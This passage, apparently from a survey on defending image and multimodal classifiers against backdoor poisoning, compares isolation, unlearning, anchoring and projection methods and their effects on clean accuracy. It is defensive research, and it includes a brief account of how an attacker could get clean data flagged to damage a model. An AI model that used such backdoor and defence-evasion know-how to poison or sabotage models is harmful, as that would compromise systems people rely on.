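Most datasets probably contain no backdoor, and a defence with a fixed isolation rate still suspects part of them. At 1%, Anti-Backdoor Learning isolates 500 images from a clean copy of CIFAR-10 and raises the loss on all of them, although every label is as good as it was before. Li and colleagues measured the cost on three datasets in 2021, and Jiang and colleagues repeated the test on five in 2024, including three of time series:

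| Dataset | Test | Ordinary training | Anti-Backdoor Learning | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2021 | 89.12% | 88.41% | 0.71 |
| Road signs | 2021 | 97.87% | 96.41% | 1.46 |
| ImageNet subset | 2021 | 89.93% | 88.31% | 1.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2024 | 89.32% | 88.04% | 1.28 |
| Road signs | 2024 | 97.91% | 96.78% | 1.13 |
| Spoken digits | 2024 | 86.24% | 84.95% | 1.29 |
| Heartbeats | 2024 | 99.60% | 97.40% | 2.20 |
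| Gestures | 2024 | 92.47% | 90.17% | 2.30 |

These losses are small in percentage points, but some are large relative to the original error rate. The share of heartbeats that the model misclassified rose more than sixfold, from 0.4% to 2.6%. A defender accepts such losses on every clean dataset in return for protection on the few that an attacker has poisoned. The results also apply only to a rate of 1%, and a defender who expected more poison and chose a higher rate would presumably lose more accuracy.

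A confidence threshold doesn't have to flag any samples, so it should do better on clean data. Li reports 97.87% accuracy for a transformer that used the defence on clean CIFAR-10, about the same as without it, but raised the threshold to 0.99 for this test. At the standard 0.95, clean accuracy fell to 88.27% when 2% of the images were poisoned, and with no poison the entire suspected set would be clean. The good result therefore depends on a threshold the defender would have to choose before knowing whether there was an attack.

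Gao and colleagues make a similar criticism of ASSET, which uses opposed losses to detect poison and whose developers assumed that the data contained some. On clean CIFAR-10, they found that ASSET flagged 37.02% of the images, or about 18,500. Another detector, CT, which also requires verified clean data, flagged 6.59%, and their own detector, Telltale, flagged 1.24%. They point out that such errors could lead a company that buys data to accuse honest contributors of poisoning it.

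The figure for ASSET may depend on details of the run. When the same researchers added only 25 poisoned images, using a clean-label attack called Narcissus, ASSET wrongly flagged 1.46% of the clean ones. It is hard to see why 25 images out of 50,000 should make so much difference. ASSET also had a high error rate in one other test, with a trigger that works only on images from one class. It flagged 37.52% of the clean images in that test and missed about a quarter of the poisoned ones.

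Some detectors divide the data into a clean group and a poisoned group whether or not both exist. Gao and colleagues tested two standard clustering methods on the features that Telltale computes. Both caught at least 97% of the images with a patch when the data was poisoned, but when it was clean they flagged 43% and 51% of it. Telltale uses a clustering method that can put everything into one group, but it still wrongly flags 1.24% of the images. That is about 620 images, slightly more than Anti-Backdoor Learning isolates at its usual rate. Deleting them would hardly matter, but penalising them could reduce accuracy by about as much as in the table above.

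### Ways to limit selection errors

A defender can split the data repeatedly instead of once. Chen, Wu and Zhou (2023), in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense*, start with the 1% of samples that have the lowest loss as provisional suspects and the 20% with the highest loss as provisionally clean. Their method, PIPD, then does the following:

1. It looks for features that are far stronger in at least one suspect than in the clean group.
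2. It adds up the values of those features for every sample in the dataset and divides the samples into a high group and a low group.
3. It adds the low group to the clean samples and repeats the process with a better estimate of what clean data looks like.

With 20% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, a patch attack still succeeded 99.81% of the time after one round but only 0.54% after two. A blended trigger's success rate took three rounds to fall, from 98.73% to 50.46% and then to 0.72%. Clean accuracy also rose slightly, from 92.98% to 94.14% in two rounds for the patch attack.

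PIPD also tolerates many errors in its initial set of suspects. In a test with 5% poisoning, the researchers replaced up to 80% of the provisional suspects with clean images. The final split still caught at least 99.6% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged at most 0.62% of the clean ones. Because the first step uses the strongest response among the suspects, not the average, a few poisoned images are enough to reveal the relevant features.

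PIPD assumes that the defender knows the dataset contains poison, and its second step always produces two groups. On clean data, it could make the same kind of error as the forced clustering that Gao and colleagues tested. Its training stage offers only limited protection. The penalty applies to a suspected sample only while the model still predicts that sample's label, so it doesn't keep raising the loss indefinitely. But if the sample is a clean image, the penalty stops only once the model misclassifies it.

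Another remedy is to leave doubtful samples out of both sets, as D-BR does with 75% of the data. Jiang and colleagues leave out a smaller group. They distrust the 20% of samples whose loss falls fastest but correct the labels of only the top 1%, and the other 19% apparently play no part in training the main classifier. When they increased the trusted share from 50% to 90%, clean accuracy rose moderately and attack success rose considerably. At 90%, with a tenth of the data poisoned, the distrusted set is just large enough to hold every poisoned image, so each clean image in it leaves a poisoned one in the trusted set.

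They also tried penalising the top 1% instead of relabelling it, which on average lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points and raised attack success by one point. At least 95% of those samples were poisoned in the attacks they examined, so false positives can't account for much of the lost accuracy. Li's result for ISSBA on Tiny ImageNet supports this, since clean accuracy there was only 46.97% even with a perfect suspected set.

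The third option is to keep the doubtful images and ignore their labels. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) introduced ASD, which does this. ASD starts with a trusted set of ten verified images per class and gradually adds samples on which the current model has low loss. Difficult clean images would never qualify this way, so ASD later trains a temporary copy of the model on the whole dataset for one epoch and adds the samples whose loss falls least, because the loss on poisoned samples tends to fall much faster. The main model trains on the trusted samples with their labels and on all the others with its own predictions as targets.

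A clean image that ASD wrongly suspects therefore loses its label but still helps the model learn what such images look like. The benefit is visible in Chen and colleagues' tests of ASD and Anti-Backdoor Learning on CIFAR-10 with the same network. ASD treats half of the dataset as suspect, so it wrongly suspected 47.7% of the clean images, yet its average clean accuracy was 93.01%, only one percentage point below that of undefended models. Anti-Backdoor Learning wrongly suspected 1.07% and averaged 89.41%. Average attack success was also slightly lower with ASD, at 1.66% compared with 2.70%.

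The ASD paper found a similar gap in its own tests. It attributes Anti-Backdoor Learning's low accuracy against two attacks (84.1% and 82.7%) to clean images in the isolated set. But ASD requires some verified images, and training took about three times as long on CIFAR-10. ASD also has no penalty to counteract poisoned samples that get into the trusted set, so it depends on keeping them out.

In all these experiments, the errors were either accidental or introduced by the researchers. An attacker who knew how a defence flags samples could try to get useful clean data flagged, so that the penalty damages the model. This would not require a working backdoor. Under the two-part objective, the clean samples most at risk are those from groups that make up a larger share of the suspected set than of the trusted set, so an attacker might do the most damage by concentrating on one class or one kind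 of image. Checking whether the suspected samples come mainly from one group would not distinguish this attack from an ordinary backdoor attack, which produces the same pattern in its target class. Treating suspects as unlabelled would limit the harm, since the model would lose some correct labels but would not train against them.

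## Experiments on the strength and duration of the penalty

A penalty on the right samples can still ruin a classifier if it is too strong or lasts too long. Plain gradient ascent does not weaken once the model stops predicting the suspected labels, so the defender has to choose the step size and when to stop. A few experiments varied these settings and little else.

### Larger steps on the same suspects

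In 2024 Li varied the size of the ascent steps in Interleaved Ensemble Unlearning. The weak network that flags images finishes training before the main network starts, so the unlearning rate could not affect which images it flagged. Li tried one, two and four times the ordinary training rate, and also an adaptive rate. Each cell gives average attack success rate, then average clean accuracy:

| Unlearning rate | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
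|---|---|---|
| Same as training rate | 0.20% / 96.96% | 0.66% / 68.45% |
| Twice | 0.19% / 91.56% | 0.02% / 65.31% |
| Four times | 0.16% / 75.87% | 0.02% / 52.77% |
| Adaptive | 0.27% / 98.09% | 0.84% / 65.97% |

Attack success was already close to zero at the lowest rate, so raising the rate on CIFAR-10 barely reduced it further and lowered clean accuracy by 21 points. Li tested five attacks, but the printed averages match only the first four. Under the fifth, clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell to 29.72% at the highest rate. Including that result would lower the average clean accuracy there to 48.16%.

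False positives can't fully explain the loss of clean accuracy. The flagging errors Li reports for three of the attacks imply that 35% to 42% of the suspected images were clean on CIFAR-10, but only 1% to 4% on Tiny ImageNet. Yet quadrupling the rate on Tiny ImageNet cut clean accuracy from 68.72% to 47.53% when the trigger was a white patch. The weak network also missed about one in eight of the patched images there, so part of the loss may come from the conflict between learning and unlearning the same backdoor.

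The best rate probably depends on the attack too, so a defender who doesn't know the attack cannot tune the rate for it. At the lowest rate on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was about 98% under four attacks but 93.84% under the fifth, which stamps a watermark on the image.

Li did not test any rate below the training rate, so the experiment doesn't show how weak the penalty can be before the backdoor survives. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) recommends a lower rate for the samples to be forgotten, and multiplies the training rate by a number below one to limit instability.

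### A rate that responds to the loss

Li's adaptive rate multiplies the training rate by

max(6 − e^(ℓ/√2)/C, 0.2)

where ℓ is the loss on the previous batch of suspected images and C is the number of classes. The multiplier stays high for a long time and then drops quickly:

| Loss on suspected images | Multiplier, 10 classes | Multiplier, 200 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 5.9 |
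| 6 | 0.2 | 5.7 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

This acts as a soft cap on the loss, at about 6 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for Tiny ImageNet. The suspected label has a probability of 0.0025 at a loss of 6 and 0.00005 at a loss of 10, so the steps on Tiny ImageNet stay large long after the prediction has changed. That may be why the adaptive rate beat every constant rate on CIFAR-10 but finished 2.5 points behind the best constant rate on Tiny ImageNet, although no experiment has tested this explanation.

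Li preferred the adaptive rate because it gives the defender one fewer setting to tune. But the formula still contains three fixed numbers, and Li reports no test of how much the results depend on them.

### Overshooting when every suspect is poisoned

In October 2025, *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* tested gradient ascent on suspected sets that contained no clean samples. The researchers trained CLIP on 500,000 image-caption pairs, of which 1,500 had a trigger and a caption containing the word "banana". They then ran gradient ascent on a separate set of 1,500 triggered pairs.

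One or two epochs of ascent could match the researchers' method, but more epochs often caused sharp drops in clean accuracy. With their batch size of 128, an epoch on 1,500 pairs is only 12 steps, so a defender could miss the best stopping point by about 12 steps.

Two details of the set-up limit how far this result extends. The ascent had no trusted term to restore clean accuracy. The researchers also say they used the same training settings as for their own method, including a learning rate that rises over the first 50 steps. If they kept that schedule here, the learning rate was still rising during the first four epochs, and the damage may have looked more sudden than it would at a constant rate.

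### Subtracting a direction in parameter space

The researchers' alternative, TBAR ("trigger removal by backdoor arithmetic"), never raises the loss by gradient ascent. It works as follows:

1. Take the backdoored model, with parameters θ, and train a copy on triggered samples with the attacker's labels. This strengthens the backdoor and gives new parameters θ′.
2. Compute the difference τ = θ′ − θ, which estimates the direction in which the backdoor grows.
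3. Go the other way from the original model, to θ − ατ, where α is a positive number chosen on validation data.

The method assumes that the backdoor and the model's ordinary abilities depend on largely separate directions, and the paper's measurements on CLIP support this. Its stability probably also comes from keeping the direction fixed, whereas ascent computes a new direction at every step, even after the model has rejected the attacker's label. With TBAR, the defender searches over a single number and can easily return to an earlier value.

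The search for α does not have to be very precise. With a warping trigger, moving α up or down by 10% changed clean accuracy by less than half a point on each of three image datasets. In the main tests on those datasets, with three attacks and 2,000 triggered images for each removal, attack success fell from at least 91% to at most 2%, and clean accuracy dropped by 1.1 to 3.8 points.

Those tests gave the defender the real trigger. In another test the researchers reconstructed it with DECREE, a method that searches for the smallest pattern that makes different images look alike to the model. They noticed that the success of the real trigger kept falling after the reconstructed one had stopped working. They therefore went on increasing α for about ten more steps, as long as clean accuracy stayed above a threshold. The threshold was 90% of the original accuracy for the smaller CLIP model and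 98% for the larger one, and it applied to gradient ascent as well. Each cell gives attack success rate, then clean accuracy:

| Model and trigger | Before | Ascent, real trigger | TBAR, real trigger | Ascent, reconstructed | TBAR, reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, patch | 84.5% / 61.7% | 8.0% / 59.9% | 0.4% / 59.3% | 8.3% / 60.4% | 0.3% / 60.3% |
| Smaller, blended | 99.7% / 61.4% | 0.0% / 59.9% | 0.1% / 60.5% | 76.4% / 56.9% | 0.9% / 55.6% |
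| Smaller, warping | 93.1% / 61.3% | 0.0% / 58.7% | 0.1% / 60.1% | 35.7% / 60.2% | 0.6% / 56.9% |
| Larger, patch | 99.9% / 74.9% | 0.0% / 74.1% | 0.1% / 74.2% | 49.3% / 74.4% | 15.3% / 74.3% |
| Larger, blended | 99.9% / 74.8% | 0.0% / 73.4% | 0.2% / 74.3% | 99.9% / 74.8% | 1.2% / 73.7% |
| Larger, warping | 99.8% / 74.8% | 0.0% / 73.2% | 0.2% / 74.1% | 0.0% / 74.1% | 0.0% / 74.4% |

Well-timed ascent did about as well as TBAR with the real trigger, but with a reconstructed trigger it often left much of the backdoor in place. For the larger model and the blended trigger, neither attack success nor clean accuracy changed noticeably, probably because the clean-accuracy threshold ended the run, or led the researchers to choose a checkpoint, before ascent had any useful effect. In the paper's plots of longer runs, ascent frequently removed the backdoor but substantially reduced clean accuracy,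 which is consistent with this explanation. A threshold on clean accuracy prevents that loss but can leave the backdoor in place.

TBAR was not perfect with reconstructed triggers either, since the patch still worked 15.3% of the time on the larger model. This part of the test omits a fourth attack, BadCLIP, because DECREE cannot detect it.

### Penalty weight and relearning

Changing the penalty's weight, λ, also changes its strength. In 2022, Chen and colleagues tested this with D-ST, which trains a new network from scratch. They kept the features and both sets of images fixed and trained only the final classifying layer, with λ at 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1. Every value above zero lowered attack success, and clean accuracy tended to fall as λ rose. Their explanation is that the suspected part of the objective changes faster than the trusted part, so a large λ makes training concentrate on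 unlearning. The gradients of the two parts are consistent with this explanation.

Their other method, D-BR, alternates ascent with relearning on trusted images, which stopped the steady loss of clean accuracy they saw under ascent alone. On CIFAR-100, D-BR had an average attack success rate of 0.07% and clean accuracy of 73.36%, compared with 0.01% and 57.69% for Anti-Backdoor Learning. The undefended models had a clean accuracy of 74.43%. Both defences removed the backdoors, so Anti-Backdoor Learning lost 16 more points of accuracy than D-BR for no benefit. But the two methods also suspected different images, so relearning may not explain the whole difference.

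Relearning can only repair damage to what the trusted images cover. If those images include missed poisoned samples, relearning will also tend to restore the backdoor. D-BR's failures against several newer attacks in 2025 tests suggest a related limit, because relearning does not correct a badly chosen suspected set.

### Anchoring the parameters

A defender can also penalise changes to the parameters themselves. The simplest anchor adds a multiple of the squared distance from the starting model. Elastic weight consolidation, a technique for teaching a network a new task without losing an old one, gives each parameter its own weight:

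(ρ/2) · Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is the starting value of parameter i, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on it, and ρ sets the overall strength. Xuan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against Textual Backdoors via Elastic Weighted Consolidation-Based Machine Unlearning*, apply this to text classifiers.

There is little evidence about what an anchor contributes to gradient ascent. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) adds ascent with a weighted anchor to a defence that already fine-tunes the model on deliberately perturbed images. The anchor comes from *Backdoor Defense with Machine Unlearning* (2022), which runs ascent on reconstructed triggers. For a blended trigger on CIFAR-10, the added step lowered attack success from 1.15% to 0.48% and clean accuracy only from 90.88% to 90.61%. But the 2024 paper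 does not test the same ascent without the anchor. Its formula also appears to measure each parameter's importance on the poisoned samples, in which case the anchor would most strongly limit changes to the parameters that the backdoor uses.

*Illuminating the Black Box* (Hoang, 2025) combines an anchor with a trusted loss, a penalty weight that rises from 0.05 to 0.20, and three final epochs of training on clean data. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, this combination reduced a patch attack's success rate from 96.51% to 5.52% and clean accuracy from 82.49% to 82.06%. Hoang acknowledges not testing the parts separately. The anchor was probably too weak to matter much, since moving all 624,000 parameters by 0.01 would have added only about 0.006 to the loss.

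Anchoring to the starting model has a more basic problem, because that model contains the backdoor. In the film-review classifier from the discussion of trigger shifting, the trigger's weight w starts at 8 and should end between −3 and 3, where the trigger changes neither a negative nor a positive prediction. Plain ascent pushes w down by 1 − p, where p is the probability of the false label, and the anchor pulls it back by ρ(8 − w). No value of ρ makes w settle in the right range. At first p is 0.993, so the push is tiny. If ρ is above about 0.018, w stops near 7 or higher and the backdoor remains. If ρ is below that, w falls to about −47 or lower before it settles, so the trigger shifts.

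The push from the bounded penalty −ln(1 − p) is strong at first and then fades, and any ρ between about 0.0002 and 0.1 leaves w in the right range. This is a calculation for a classifier with one trigger weight, and no published experiment has checked it in a real network, but it suggests that anchors suit penalties that fade. Robust Gradient Ascent avoids the difficulty by anchoring to a clean model, if the defender has one.

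Hu and colleagues restrict the changes differently, by training only a small set of added weights. This limits the kinds of change training can make but not their size, and Garg and colleagues found that the gradients can still grow very large.

### Projecting the unlearning gradient

Instead of limiting every change, a defender can try to remove only the part of each step that affects trusted data. The 2023 method of Hoang and colleagues (a different Hoang) protects the main directions in which each layer's inputs vary over the trusted data. If the columns of a matrix M hold those directions, the method replaces the gradient g of the layer's weights with

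g − g·M·Mᵀ

If an input r lies entirely within those directions, the remaining gradient multiplied by r is zero, so the step does not change the layer's output for that input. In practice, the method keeps enough directions to reach 90% or 95% of the total variation, by one measure, and does not protect the part of the input outside them.

In one test, the researchers unlearned 500 correctly labelled aeroplane photographs from CIFAR-10. Correct labels make this a hard case for any method that lowers the label's probability. Even so, the test error was 9.86%, compared with 9.78% after retraining without those photographs, and the error on the photographs themselves was 9.92%, compared with 9.28%. Unlearning took 88 seconds and retraining took 1,021. Besides projection, the method used a bounded loss and early stopping to restrain the unlearning.

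*UPGP*, published in 2026, applies projection to the loss gradients used in unlearning backdoors. A small ascent step changes the trusted loss by roughly the step size times the inner product of the trusted and unlearning gradients. If the trusted gradient is (1, 0) and the unlearning gradient is (3, 4), the inner product is 3. Projection removes the shared part of the unlearning gradient and leaves (0, 4), which reduces the inner product to zero. The paper reports a large reduction in attack success with no drop in accuracy on the main task. However, projection is only guaranteed to protect the trusted loss for small steps, since both gradients change as the model moves.

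Projection has two likely weaknesses that these tests don't address. If the trusted set contains many undetected poisoned samples, the method may protect the trigger's direction. It may also fail to protect the features that a rare class depends on, because a rare class contributes little to the total variation.

### What a defender can monitor

Most of these methods still need a stopping rule, and a defender without the real trigger cannot measure attack success. The easiest measure to track is how many suspected samples the classifier still assigns to the suspected label. This count shows whether ascent has had any effect, but the CLIP tests indicate that it is not enough to decide when to stop. In those tests, the real trigger kept getting weaker after the reconstructed one had stopped working, so stopping at that point would have been too early. In other cases, the trigger may already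 have started to shift by then.

Measures on the forgotten samples can also change abruptly. *Go Beyond Your Means* (2025) studies unlearning in speech recognition and stops when the word error rate on the forgotten recordings reaches 75%. The rate typically stayed fairly stable for the first epochs and then jumped, often crossing the whole range from 60% to 80% within one epoch. The paper concludes that the exact threshold matters little. However, a defender who checks only once per epoch may get no warning before the model changes greatly, so it would be safer to check every few steps and save the parameters each time.

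Hoang tracks the network's attention with heat maps of the image regions that most influence a prediction. The ratio of attention on the trigger to attention on the object fell from 1.88 to 0.60 during unlearning. Computing this ratio requires knowing where the trigger is, and the ratio means little if the trigger covers the whole image. A defender could still inspect heat maps of suspected images by eye. Hoang suggests stopping a run if attention has not shifted after five to seven epochs, but reports no failed run that would test this advice.

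A defender can measure clean accuracy on a trusted set without the trigger, but it can be slow to show damage because it changes only when a prediction changes. If the probability of the correct label falls from 0.99 to 0.51, the sample still counts as correct, although its loss has risen from 0.01 to 0.67. The loss on individual trusted samples should give an earlier warning, especially among the few per cent with the highest loss. The average loss is less useful because the penalty can scale up the logits, which lowers the loss on samples the model classifies correctly. The defender should also keep some trusted samples out of training, since the model may continue to fit the ones it trains on while getting worse at others.

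Small trusted sets also give noisy accuracy estimates. With 250 samples and a true accuracy of 95%, the standard error is 1.4 points, so a real loss of one or two points can easily go unnoticed. Comparing predictions on the same samples before and after unlearning reduces this noise, but it does not help with rare classes. If a class makes up 1% of the data, a random set of 250 will contain two or three examples of it on average, and about one set in twelve will contain none.

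A balanced set helps only if it is large. The researchers chose settings in the CLIP tests using 5,000 images spread over 1,000 classes, or five per class. If the smaller model lost all its accuracy on 100 average classes and none on the rest, its overall accuracy would fall by about six points, roughly what the 90% threshold allowed. A defender who cares about particular rare classes would have to collect extra trusted examples of them and set a separate limit for each.
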